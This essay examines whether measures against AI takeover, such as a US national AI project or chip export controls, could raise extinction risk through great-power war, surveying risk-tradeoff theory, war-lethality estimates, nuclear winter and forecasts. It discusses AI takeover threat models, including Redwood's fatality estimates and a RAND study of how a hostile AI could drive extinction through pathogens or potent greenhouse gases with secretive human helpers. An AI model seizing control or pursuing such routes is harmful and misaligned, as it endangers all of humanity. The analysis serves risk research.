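# How reducing the risk of AI takeover could raise the risk of extinction through great-power war

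## What it means for AI safety work to backfire through war

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. Much of it addresses AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. Some proposed measures against takeover are technical, such as alignment research, which aims to make an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Others are political, such as export controls on advanced chips, government-run AI projects, and treaties that would halt AI development. The United States and China both treat AI as a source of military strength, so a political measure in one country can change how the other judges its intentions. Some researchers therefore worry that a measure could lower the chance of takeover but raise the chance of a catastrophic war.

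Suppose the United States gathers its AI development into one guarded national project, which lowers the chance of AI takeover because engineers can work carefully instead of racing commercial competitors. But China's leaders see a rival about to acquire a technology that could decide any future conflict, and they cannot check what the project is for. They may rush their own weapons programmes, or attack while they still can. If the two countries then fight with weapons that AI helped to design, they might kill far more people than a nuclear war would, conceivably everyone.

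Political science has a standard explanation for why an alarmed state might attack. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay on how rapid AI progress could lead to armed conflict, takes it from James Fearon's work on why rational states go to war. If a state's rival is about to get a superweapon, the state might prefer to pay the rival for a promise never to use it, and both would be better off than if they fought. But nothing would hold the rival to that promise once it had the weapon. The first state may then choose preventive war, attacking now because it expects to be weaker later.

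This argument is theoretical, since nobody has observed a safety measure setting off such a war, and each step could fail. The measure might not reduce takeover risk, the rival might not feel threatened, threatened leaders might still decide against war, and a war might end long before it killed everyone.

### Takeover, extinction and war

Extinction means the death of every human being. An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. On the usual view, a lasting AI takeover is an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies, because people lose the power to decide their own future. Takeover and extinction are therefore different outcomes, and they may differ greatly.

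Redwood Research is a non-profit that studies how developers can keep control of AI systems that might work against them. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, it guesses that a takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction and would kill about half of all living people on average. Most of the danger comes from industrial expansion. AI systems with total power and no interest in people would probably boil the oceans or strip the planet for materials, killing everyone as a side effect. But sparing people would probably delay such systems by less than a month and take well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Even a faint preference for human survival might therefore be enough for them to spare people, and Redwood thinks such a preference is more likely than not. It puts the chance of extinction through industrial expansion at about 15%,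 and adds smaller amounts for systems that actively want people dead and for killing during the takeover itself.

Redwood calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. A reader who replied to them accepted the outline of the argument but gave only a 10–15% chance that the AI systems would care about people even a little, which suggests a far higher chance of extinction after a takeover than Redwood estimates. Redwood also holds that moderate disagreement about this number should not change what anyone does. That seems right for someone deciding whether takeover is worth preventing at all, but the number matters much more to someone comparing takeover with a war that kills everyone, because it determines how much preventing a takeover reduces the risk of extinction.

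War and extinction are also distinct. Great-power war here means direct, large-scale fighting between the militarily strongest states, today chiefly the United States, China and Russia. Such a war could kill hundreds of millions of people and still leave survivors. An article in Scientific American argues that even if all of the more than 12,000 warheads now held by nine countries went off, the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely not kill everyone, because people are too numerous and too spread out.

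The worry about extinction depends on novel weapons of mass destruction, meaning ones that do not yet exist or that no state has yet deployed. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies worst-case outcomes from AI, describes how advanced AI could affect the likelihood and severity of war. Faster weapons development could make the future look all-or-nothing to rival governments, which raises the stakes of any confrontation between them. New weapons more destructive than nuclear ones would make a total war deadlier.

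### Trade-offs between risks

Policy analysts have described this pattern in public health and environmental law. In *Risk vs. Risk*, Graham and Wiener (1995) collected cases in which efforts to reduce one danger had created or enlarged others. In their terms, the "target risk" is the danger a measure is meant to reduce, and the "countervailing risk" is the danger it raises as a side effect.

Car airbags are a familiar example. Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, cites the American road-safety regulator's count of lives saved and lost from the airbag's introduction in the 1980s to 1997. Driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers. Passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children.

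Graham and Wiener sort such trade-offs into four types, which Esty (1996) summarizes in *What's the Risk in Risk?*, a review of their book. In a *risk offset*, the side effect reduces the benefit the measure was meant to bring. For example, people who own fuel-efficient cars drive more, which uses up some of the fuel they would have saved. In a *risk substitution*, the same people face a different danger, as when a city puts less chlorine in its drinking water and its residents get less cancer but more water-borne disease. In a *risk transfer*, the kind of harm stays the same but falls on different people. Passenger airbags, for instance, protect adults in a crash but kill some children. In a *risk transformation*, different people suffer a different kind of harm, as when cleaning up a toxic waste site lowers the neighbours' risk of disease but causes industrial accidents among the workers.

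The AI case is a risk substitution, because all of humanity bears both the danger of takeover and the danger of a war that kills everyone, and reducing the first raises the second. The label depends on how an analyst defines the risk and the population affected. If the target risk is human extinction from any cause, the case is an offset, because deaths in the war subtract directly from the deaths avoided. A war that stopped short of extinction would be closer to a transformation, because it would fall hardest on the countries that fought it and on their neighbours, many of whom had no say in the measure that provoked it.

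Graham and Wiener also explain why capable people miss countervailing risks. As Esty recounts their argument, a regulator easily disregards harm outside the agency's mandate, particularly when the harm is spread thinly over people who have no voice in the decision. Similarly, a researcher who judges a proposal by its effect on takeover risk may never consult specialists in nuclear deterrence, and those specialists may have no view about AI takeover.

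Wiener nonetheless thinks it "almost sure" that three decades of American risk regulation did more good than harm. He lists his examples to show that side effects are widespread, but he does not vouch for each one and suspects that analysts have exaggerated some. Whipple (1985), in *Redistributing Risk*, had already conceded that many safety rules, perhaps most, work without conspicuously shifting risk. So the possibility that a measure against AI takeover has a countervailing risk is little evidence that the measure is bad. The regulatory record is, if anything, mild evidence in the measure's favor. But it is a weak guide, because regulators could count the deaths airbags caused and prevented and then change the design, whereas nobody would be left to correct a policy after a war that ended in extinction.

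Some measures avoid the trade-off by reducing both risks. Wiener describes a curve showing the combinations of protection against two risks that a society can achieve with its current means. Weakening every airbag moves society along the curve, because fewer children are killed but fewer adults are saved. A better-designed airbag that kills fewer children and saves more adults moves society to a better curve, and Wiener calls such an option "risk-superior". The equivalent for AI, which is possible in principle, would be a measure that made both takeover and war less likely.

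### Displacement and backfire

Wiener corrects the waste-site example in a way that applies equally to war. Clean-up workers get hurt, but they would have run some risk in other jobs too, so only the difference between the two risks counts against the clean-up.

A great-power war could happen whether or not anyone works on AI safety, and people saved from an AI takeover might die in it. This is displacement, in which people saved from one danger remain exposed to others that have become no more likely. In a backfire, the intervention causes harm that would not otherwise have happened. The two are easy to confuse because in both, an intervention prevents a takeover and a war then kills everyone.

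Suppose 10 out of 100 possible futures end in AI takeover, and assume for now that takeover is as bad as extinction. An intervention prevents takeover in one of those 10. If that future then has a 5% chance of ending in a war that kills everyone, the intervention gains 0.95 of a future instead of 1. With a 50% chance of such a war it gains 0.5, and with a 100% chance it gains nothing. Displacement can't make the gain negative, because without the intervention that future would have been lost anyway.

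The intervention can backfire only if it adds danger to the 90 futures that would have escaped takeover without it. Suppose these futures also carry a 5% chance of a war that kills everyone, so 4.5 of them would be lost even without the intervention. The table compares the outcomes if the intervention leaves that chance at 5% and if it raises it to 7%. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

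| | Lost to takeover | Lost to war | Total lost out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 10 | 4.5 | 14.5 |
| Intervention, war chance stays at 5% | 9 | 4.55 | 13.55 |
| Intervention, war chance rises to 7% | 9 | 6.37 | 15.37 |

In the last row, the intervention prevents one takeover, but nearly two more futures are lost to war. The gain and loss cancel out if the chance of war rises from 5% to a little over 6%. Such a small increase can cancel the benefit of preventing one takeover because it applies to all 91 futures without a takeover. Likewise, an intervention that prevented the one takeover and also cut the chance of war from 5% to 4% would save 1.86 futures, almost double the gain from preventing the takeover alone.

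These figures change if people can survive a takeover. If a takeover has a 25% chance of killing everyone, as Redwood guesses, preventing one prevents only 0.25 expected extinctions. Subtracting the 0.05 chance that the rescued future ends in a war that kills everyone leaves a net benefit of 0.20, before any backfire. Displacement alone could now reverse the benefit. If the rescued future had more than a 25% chance of ending in such a war, preventing the takeover would increase expected extinctions even though no danger had grown. Backfire also becomes easier, because raising the chance of such a war by about 0.2 percentage points, instead of one full point, would cancel the gain. The original figures still hold for someone who counts existential catastrophes instead of extinctions, because permanent loss of control is a catastrophe whether or not people survive it. Analysts who agree on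 every probability could therefore disagree about whether an intervention did more harm than good.

### War among the other worries

War is one of many ways people in AI safety think their own work might do harm. Schmied (2026) lists the ones he takes seriously in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, a post on an online forum for effective altruists. He writes in half a sentence that many governance interventions could increase the risk of great-power conflict, but does not say how. He adds that technical research can indirectly affect the same political variables, and that these effects can outweigh its direct ones.

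False security is a more familiar worry. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, warn that visible progress on alignment may persuade companies and governments to skip precautions they would otherwise have taken. They also describe a "dangerous valley", in which research makes a system safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it but not safe enough for the release to benefit society. Without the research, the developer would not have released it. Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI risk, applies similar reasoning to the choice of research topics. In a passage quoted in Anthony DiGiovanni's compilation *Quotes: Recent discussions of backfire risks in AI safety*, Dai argues that company leaders will hold back a system while problems they understand remain unsolved, so solving those problems brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve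 the ones they do not understand.

Safety work may also speed up AI development, since more obedient systems are more useful products. Guest and colleagues worry that some alignment work advances capabilities more than safeguards. Schmied points out that safety activity contributed, to varying extents, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the companies that later led the AI race.

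Other worries concern power. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, described a tension in a November 2025 interview that DiGiovanni also excerpts. Some people who fear catastrophe from AI want there to be only a few developers, since a few can coordinate more easily and are easier for a government to regulate. But this would leave a very powerful technology in very few hands, which Toner thinks has gone badly in the past. Guest and colleagues make a related point about alignment. If the person or group an AI system obeys means harm, making the system more obedient helps them do it. Schmied suggests that a takeover by humans might even be worse than one by AI.

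The last commonly listed way for AI safety work to backfire is polarisation, in which activists turn people against their cause. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, said in an October 2025 interview that whatever a person is trying to do in AI, some coalition is trying to do the exact opposite.

In Graham and Wiener's terms, false security and faster AI progress are mainly offsets. They come back as takeover risk, so an analyst who tracked only takeover risk would eventually notice them. War and concentrated power are substitutions, which are different risks, so that analyst could correctly measure a fall in takeover risk and miss them completely. Guest and colleagues mostly don't cover these substitutions. They focus on accidents and misuse and exclude what they call structural risk, the danger that arises from how AI shapes the competitive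 environment, which includes war between rival states. They do expect many of their points to apply there too.

How much added risk of war a person will accept to prevent AI takeover depends heavily on how likely they think takeover is. Rob Wiblin, who conducted both interviews, noted that equally well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control anywhere from one in a thousand to one in two. A measure that removes a tenth of the takeover risk would lower it by five percentage points if the chance is one in two, but by only 0.01 percentage points if it is one in a thousand. In the second case, a very slight increase in the risk of war would cancel the benefit.

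Most of the people who compile these worries still favour AI safety work. Guest and colleagues are confident that funders and developers can control the problems they describe, and that alignment efforts will then be very beneficial overall. DiGiovanni is the exception, since he doubts that anyone can weigh such effects precisely enough to call an intervention good or bad in expectation. Karnofsky continues his own efforts, though he thinks the odds that they do good may be barely better than even. Schmied puts the chance that AI safety has been net positive so far at about 60%, but with "very low credal resilience", meaning that modest new evidence could change his estimate a lot. It covers the field's record up to June 2026, before any government had tried the most confrontational of the measures that might provoke a war.

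## Could a great-power war with new weapons kill everyone?

The risk of extinction from a great-power war is the probability that such a war happens multiplied by the probability that it would cause extinction if it did, called lethality given war. Great powers have fought each other about twice a century for the past five centuries, so analysts can estimate the probability of war from history, though the record is thin. No war has come close to killing everyone, so estimates of lethality depend on arguments about weapons that mostly do not exist yet.

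### How likely is a great-power war?

Stephen Clare studied the question for Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving. In *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, Clare (2022) estimated that by 2100 there is about a 35% chance of a serious, direct conflict between great powers, about a 10% chance of a war deadlier than the Second World War, and a 0.1% to 1% chance of an extinction-level war. Separately, he put the chance of an existential disaster due to great-power war at 1% to 2%. He counts the United States, China, India and Russia as great powers. He has no academic background in international relations, though he interviewed about 20 experts, and he expects some of his probabilities to change tenfold as research continues.

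The first three numbers come from the record of past wars. At two great-power wars a century, the chance of one starting in any year is about 2%. If that rate had never changed, the chance of getting from 1945 to 2022 without a major one was about 21%, which is lucky but plausible. Perhaps, though, nuclear deterrence and trade have made such wars rarer. Later in 2022, Clare made a more formal estimate, giving 35% credence to an unchanged rate and 65% to a rate four-fifths lower. Over the next 77 years, the unchanged rate implies a 79% chance of war and the lower rate about 27%. The weighted average is 45%, up from his earlier best guess of 35%, even though he thought it more likely than not that the world had become safer.

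Other forecasts are broadly similar. Five members of Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, gave 23.5% as their answer to Clare's question. *Composite model* (2026), a personal web page that collects war forecasts, lists a 35% forecast from the forecasting site Metaculus for a third world war before 2050. That implies about 1.8% a year, more than double the rate in Clare's 45%. The page also lists forecasts from the firm Good Judgment of a 29% chance of a full blockade of Taiwan by 2030 and a 20% chance of a full invasion. The page's figures are second-hand and the forecasts change over time, and a war over Taiwan would become a great-power war only if the United States fought. Any estimate from one in four to one in two by 2100 seems reasonable, but none of these forecasts separates out the risk from competition over AI.

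### Do past wars show how bad the next could get?

Clare's estimate for an extinction-level war extrapolates from the sizes of earlier wars. Most wars are small and a few are enormous. Several researchers think battle deaths follow a *power law*, in which the probability of a war of size *x* is proportional to *x*<sup>−α</sup>. A smaller α means a larger share of very large wars. Clare and Martin (2022), in *How bad could a war get?*, reviewed six papers and a book and found estimates of α between 1.35 and 1.74, with a mean of 1.60. At that value, raising a threshold for deaths tenfold makes wars that exceed it only about four times as rare. The formula has no upper limit, so it allows for wars larger than the Second World War.

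The political scientist Bear Braumoeller used a curve of this kind in his book *Only the Dead*. By his parameters, any war with at least 1,000 battle deaths has a 1 in 200 chance of becoming twice as bad as the Second World War and a 3 in 10,000 chance of reaching 8 billion battle deaths, roughly everyone alive. Most of these wars are between minor powers. Clare considered two cases. If war is as dangerous as ever, he doubled the 3 in 10,000 figure to allow for civilian deaths and expected one war every two years until 2100. If war has become safer, he left the figure unchanged and expected one war every five years. He multiplied the chance per war by the expected number of wars and got about 1%, the top of his earlier range.

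Arden Koehler of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours objected that a war would be unlikely to continue once 90% of people were dead. Clare and Martin partly agreed. Only two of the works they reviewed had tested curves other than a power law, and in both cases other curves also fitted the data. The political scientists Cioffi-Revilla and Midlarsky argued in 2004 that enormous wars are rarer than a power law predicts, because the public turns against a war as it draws more people in and because very large wars become too complex to run. Clare and Martin found neither explanation fully convincing.

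Vasco Grilo, who writes on catastrophic risks, disputed the extrapolation in *Can a war cause human extinction?* For each year from 1816 to 2014, he calculated the share of the world's population who died as combatants in war. He kept the deadliest tenth of the years, fitted 111 types of curve to them, and took the median prediction of the 100 that fitted best. This gave an annual probability of extinction of 6.36 × 10<sup>−14</sup>, or about one in 16 trillion. In the worst year on record, combatant deaths came to 0.15% of the world's population, so even with an equal number of civilian deaths added, the data include nothing close to extinction.

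But curves that fitted almost equally well gave annual probabilities from zero to 15.7%. The power law gave 0.0122%, almost the same as Clare's figure. Grilo's tiny number therefore depends on his choice of the median, which is barely affected by the few high estimates. The mean of the same fits would exceed 0.15% a year, or more than 10% by 2100, which nobody in the dispute defends. Aaron Clauset, who studies the statistics of war, also told Grilo that his measure of fit works poorly for data with such fat tails.

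Clare replied that his own estimates had probably been too high but that Grilo's were far too low. He argued that machine guns, bombs and globalisation had changed how large a war could get by the Second World War, and that technology has changed it again since. Grilo answered that destructive capability has not clearly risen in recent decades, and that his figure is only a starting point to which one could add evidence about weapons. In *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, Grilo (2024) repeated the analysis with data from 1400 to 2000 and did not change his view.

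Neither extrapolation deserves much weight, because the data include no war in which a state used a weapon that could threaten the whole species. Many of the wars came before nuclear weapons existed, and no state has used one in war since 1945. A curve fitted to those wars may describe how fighting escalates, but it cannot predict what a new weapon would do to people on the other side of the world. Clare has since given a wider range in 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*, where he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe directly due to war in the next century between 0.05% and 2%.

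### Nuclear winter

Nuclear weapons are the most destructive weapons states have today, and in the worst scenarios most of their victims would starve. Burning cities would send soot into the stratosphere, where rain can't wash it out. The soot would block sunlight for years, cooling the land and causing harvests to fail even in countries that took no part in the war.

Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated how soot would change the climate, how that would affect crops and fisheries, and how many calories would be available in each country if international food trade stopped. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of possible causes of extinction, reports their main findings that a war between India and Pakistan could kill over 2 billion people, and one between the United States and Russia over 5 billion. The second figure assumes 150 million tonnes of soot. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight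 Reduction Scenarios*, a study of emergency diets, starts from the same amount but treats it as only one possible outcome, because no one knows how many cities would burn or how much of their smoke would rise high enough. The 2025 review also cites Reisner and colleagues, who predict much less soot and a milder result.

According to *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross 2025), scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly predicted severe cooling since the 1980s, while scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons have mostly disputed it. Both groups largely accept that a great deal of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the whole planet, but they disagree about whether enough soot would reach it. Ross clearly sides with the university scientists and thinks the weapons laboratories have an interest in making nuclear war look survivable. A United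 Nations panel should report in 2027.

The National Academies published *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent review requested by the US Congress. Its committee ran no models of its own, gave no death toll, and did not cover radioactive fallout. It found that uncertainty builds up at every step from detonation to famine. Many older studies had assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than states now own. Some had also assumed that an attacker would fire its whole arsenal, when about half is more likely. The committee proposed that future studies model a large exchange of 2,000 warheads.

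So Xia and colleagues' estimate of 5 billion deaths is best read as a severe case, and the error could be large in either direction. Even so, it leaves more than a billion people alive. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear War, Nuclear Winter, and Human Extinction*, among the gloomiest accounts, predicts a mass extinction event in which *most* humans die of famine. Clare and Martin report that forecasters on Metaculus gave a 45% chance of more than 4 billion deaths if at least 1,000 warheads went off, but only a 2% chance of extinction in the same scenario. Clare and Martin thought the 45% figure too high, and few people had contributed to it.

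### Why killing billions is far from killing everyone

A catastrophe that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000. Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who wrote the Scientific American article on AI and extinction, thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. The last survivors would be the hardest to kill because they would live on islands, in remote valleys, or in countries with food and few enemies. New Zealand is the usual example. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* examines which hardy crops could feed its people in a nuclear winter, assuming the worst case, in which all foreign trade ends.

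Luisa Rodriguez, whose work on civilisational collapse Clare relies on, gives an example in which 800,000 survivors live in 80 separate groups and each group has a 90% chance of dying out. The chance that all of them die out is 0.9^80, or about 1 in 5,000. This assumes the groups' fates are independent, but a nuclear winter or a pandemic would strike many of them at once. If a single cause could kill every group, having many groups would offer much less protection.

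A war could also lead to extinction later. In a reply to *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, one reader pointed out that survivors who permanently lost industrial technology would be more exposed to natural disasters, and that the loss might itself count as an existential catastrophe. A reply to *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* makes the broader claim that most of the existential risk from nuclear war comes from its effects on later dangers and on the kind of governments that follow. Clare estimates that, if a war occurs, the chance of a second disaster killing off a weakened humanity is about 1 in 10,000, because he expects recovery to be fairly quick. Those who worry about bad governments mostly have in mind an existential catastrophe with survivors, which does not belong in an estimate of extinction.

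RAND's 2025 study tested most directly whether a catastrophe that caused mass death could also cause extinction. Its three researchers began with the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to construct one using nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change. They asked only whether a hostile AI could succeed, not whether it would try. They found that nuclear weapons probably could not kill everyone, and that ordinary warming would not because people could move towards the poles. Deliberate heating of the planet could cause extinction, however. Industry can make greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the plastic people make each year, could leave nowhere habitable.

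The team also found extinction by pathogen plausible. They judged that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with nearly 100% lethality and spread it quickly worldwide. The main obstacle was that some communities would cut themselves off once they saw what was happening, so an AI would have to reach them some other way. The team concluded that an AI would need to have extinction as a goal, control the relevant physical systems, have human helpers who kept its secret for long enough, and be able to carry on after society had collapsed.

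Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects that an AI that had already taken control could spend as long as it liked finding survivors. This is a good objection for AI takeover, but it applies much less to war. Governments at war want to win or survive, and a government whose society has collapsed will not send expeditions to remote islands to look for survivors. If RAND is right that none of its scenarios could happen by accident, war between humans is less likely to cause extinction than a hostile AI. However, RAND's study did not cover several states using different weapons on one another in the same year, when famine and disease together might kill people who would have survived either alone.

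### What new weapons would change

In Clare's model, over 99% of the existential risk comes from future weapons, and it takes three steps. First, someone has to invent a transformative military technology this century, which he thinks is more likely than not. Then a state has to deploy it, with a probability of 30% to 70% if a great-power war occurs. Finally, the deployed weapon has to cause an existential catastrophe, with a probability of 0.5% to 25%. If the first step has a probability of 50%, multiplying the three gives a risk of under 0.1% to almost 9% if a great-power war occurs. Clare adds a smaller chance that such weapons cause a disaster without any war, so part of his 1% to 2% estimate comes from arms races and accidents in peacetime.

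Several of the academics he consulted "kind of hated" the model. They complained that it leaves out feedback, such as new weapons making states more or less hostile, and that it ignores smaller states. One reader added that countries such as Britain, France or Israel might build the most important weapons. These criticisms are fair. The last range is wide because so little is known about the step that matters most.

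The main argument for expecting much worse weapons is historical. The historian Ian Morris estimates that Western war-making capacity grew about fiftyfold between 1900 and 2000, though he calls this a guess. Someone in 1930 who extrapolated from machine guns and mustard gas would not have predicted the hydrogen bomb. But more capable weapons need not be more lethal to humanity. A reader of Clare and Martin observed that a weapon twice as accurate needs only about an eighth of the explosive force to destroy the same target, and that armies generally want to make an enemy surrender, rather than to exterminate it. Most new military technology, including drones and hypersonic missiles, does not help reach people far from the fighting. To threaten everyone, a weapon has to spread by itself or damage something that everyone depends on.

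Engineered pathogens can spread by themselves, which makes them poor weapons for a state that hopes to survive, since an infection nobody can contain will also reach its own people. A government might accept that danger if it had a vaccine it trusted, if it meant the pathogen as a last-resort deterrent, or if it was losing. States have been willing to build contagious weapons. The Soviet Union prepared smallpox as a weapon during the Cold War, after signing the treaty that banned biological weapons. There has been no world war since modern genetic engineering began, so whether a great power would release an engineered pathogen in one is untested.

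Mirror bacteria are a more extreme possibility. Many of the molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, called left- and right-handed. All known organisms use the same handedness for their main building blocks, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite one. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that the immune defences of people, animals and plants might largely fail to recognise such an organism, and that it might also escape the natural enemies that keep ordinary bacteria in check. If so, it could persist in the environment and attack crops as well as people, which would make isolation a much weaker defence than RAND assumed. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, and the scientists thought it would take at least a decade. They called for a halt to work aimed at creating one. A mirror bacterium would be useless for winning a war, so the main risks here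 are that a state builds one as a deterrent and the deterrent fails, or that a secret programme has an accident.

AI could shorten the time between an idea and a working weapon. AI developers' published judgements are only indirect evidence of this, because most concern whether a model would help people with little training make weapons that already exist. Anthropic first applied stricter safeguards in May 2025, when it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give such help. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent in July. Neither company claimed to have shown that its model made an attack possible. Anthropic's policy at the time also had a higher threshold for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme, for example by designing novel weapons. The company judged that Opus 4 did not need the safeguards attached to that threshold. In December 2025 the British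 government's AI Security Institute reported that the best models gave better troubleshooting advice on laboratory experiments than experts with doctorates.

AI systems have become much more capable since then, so we cannot conclude from those judgements that today's systems fall short. But a great power already employs skilled biologists and weapons designers, so help that transforms what an amateur can do may add little to what such a state can do. AI would matter for extinction if it led to a new kind of weapon, or if it compressed years of research into months and a state deployed something before anyone understood its effects. Clare thinks the second possibility is more likely in war, when armies under pressure may use systems they have not properly tested. AI could also speed up work on vaccines, detection and protective equipment, which would help against a pandemic no matter who started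 it.

### What forecasters expect from each cause

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on short-term questions, to estimate these dangers separately and argue with one another for months. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament in 2022 and published the results in 2023. The organisers defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The median forecasts for extinction by 2100 were as follows:

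| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% |
| AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Any cause | 1% | 6% |

The experts' probability of extinction from engineered pathogens was a hundred times the superforecasters', and months of debate barely narrowed the gap. Superforecasters have the better record on questions that resolve within a year or two, but nobody has a record of predicting extinction. Both groups also underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. If AI matters as much to weapons research as it does to mathematics, both groups' forecasts for engineered pathogens may be too low.

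Most surveys by cause, before and after the tournament, have used thresholds other than extinction. An exception is cited in *Risks from great power conflicts* (Tse 2018), in which academics at an Oxford conference put the risk of extinction from nuclear war this century at 1%, about twice the tournament experts' median. A later survey with the Open Nuclear Network, which works on preventing nuclear war, asked about a nuclear catastrophe with more than 10 million deaths by 2045. *Composite model* lists the answers as 5% from experts and 1% from superforecasters. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity experts about a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. Their median was 0.3% a year, which rose to 1.5% if AI matched a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. This suggests that AI could substantially raise the risk of such an epidemic,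 but extinction would mean tens of thousands of times as many deaths as the survey's threshold.

None of these surveys asked about a great-power war fought with whatever weapons exist at the time. Official assessments divide the subject in the same way. A report by RAND (2024) for the US Department of Homeland Security assessed AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. The only war on that list is nuclear, so a war in which AI helped a state make a pathogen would be split between AI and pandemics.

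### A range for lethality given war

Dividing the forecast chance of extinction from war by the forecast chance of war gives the implied chance that such a war would kill everyone. The tournament had no question about great-power war, so the last two rows use Clare's 35% as the chance of war. For the chance of extinction, they use the sum of the tournament's median forecasts of extinction from nuclear war and from engineered pathogens, on the assumption that every such extinction would come through a great-power war. That assumption makes the result too high, but leaving out other kinds of weapon makes it too low.

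| Forecast | War by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Implied lethality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clare, 2022 | 35% | 0.1% to 1% | 0.3% to 3% |
| Samotsvety | 23.5% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 35% | 0.08% | 0.2% |
| Tournament experts | 35% | 1.55% | 4% |

A defensible range for the chance that a great-power war at some unknown date this century would kill everyone is 0.1% to 5%, with about 1% as a central guess. This range summarizes opinions that are not independent, because the people who hold them read the same few studies. Someone who thinks states will never build a weapon that endangers their own population could reasonably go below 0.1%. To go well above 5%, someone would have to think it likely that such weapons will exist, that a state will use them, and that they will reach people who are hiding from them.

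The estimate depends most on when the war is fought. A war in the next few years, fought mainly with today's arsenals, belongs near the bottom of the range or below it, even if it killed billions. The top of the range applies to a war fought after several states had built weapons that spread by themselves. A preventive war would probably come early, since its purpose is to strike before the rival's new weapon is ready. It would therefore tend to be less lethal than the war its planners feared, unless it lasted long enough for both sides to finish and use their new weapons.

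## Staying ahead of China: national AI projects and chip export controls

Developers need time to test an advanced AI system for safety, look for signs that it pursues goals of its own, and fix the problems they find. They may skip some of this work if a rival is close behind. Some people therefore want to reduce the risk of AI takeover by keeping the United States well ahead of China. A developer with a year's lead could spend six months on safety and still finish first.

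Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in a series of essays in June 2024. As Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) recount in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, he wanted the United States to be able to "cash in" parts of its lead for extra alignment work once AI began improving itself rapidly. The United States would then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

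Others argue that if someone is going to build superintelligence anyway, it would be better for a careful state to do it than a careless one, so a halt by the careful state alone would make matters worse. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a mathematical study of whether states would agree to a moratorium, quotes a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that a halt by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute was concerned about innovation and national power, but its warning is also a safety argument for anyone who expects a Chinese project to take less care.

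There is some evidence that close competition makes developers less careful. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume of essays from RAND, Miles Brundage notes that the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed the company to relax its safeguards if competitors did so. Companies had sometimes held back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 they were giving outside testers a few days or weeks. Brundage accepts that more practised testing explains part of the change.

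The weakest part of the case for staying ahead of China is the assumption that the leader would give up some of its lead, since the lead makes AI safer only if it does. An American company's nearest competitor is usually another American company, so a national lead over China gives no single developer time to spare. Rendall and his co-authors add that the Trump administration has made "global AI dominance" its aim and has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

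### A national project and chip controls

A government could end the rivalry between its own companies by merging their work. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as the most competent people. The commission wanted to win the race, while others favour a national project for safety's sake. Katzke and Futerman (2024) observed soon afterwards in *The Manhattan Trap* that the idea had not yet influenced policy much. Private companies still build the leading American systems.

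Export controls, by contrast, have been in force since 2022. They are meant to lengthen the American lead by denying China the processors needed to train large models. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, the US government loosened the controls in December 2025 to let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell its older H200 to selected Chinese customers, provided that each chip passed through the United States for inspection and a 25% duty. Nvidia still could not sell its newer Blackwell and Rubin chips to China.

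The US tightened its export controls again in November 2026. dpa-AFX's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips* describes new rules that require a licence to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, and oblige data centres that use American chips to check their customers more strictly. The rules target smuggling and Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. A day later, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping even the chips it was allowed to sell to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. It gave no reason, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

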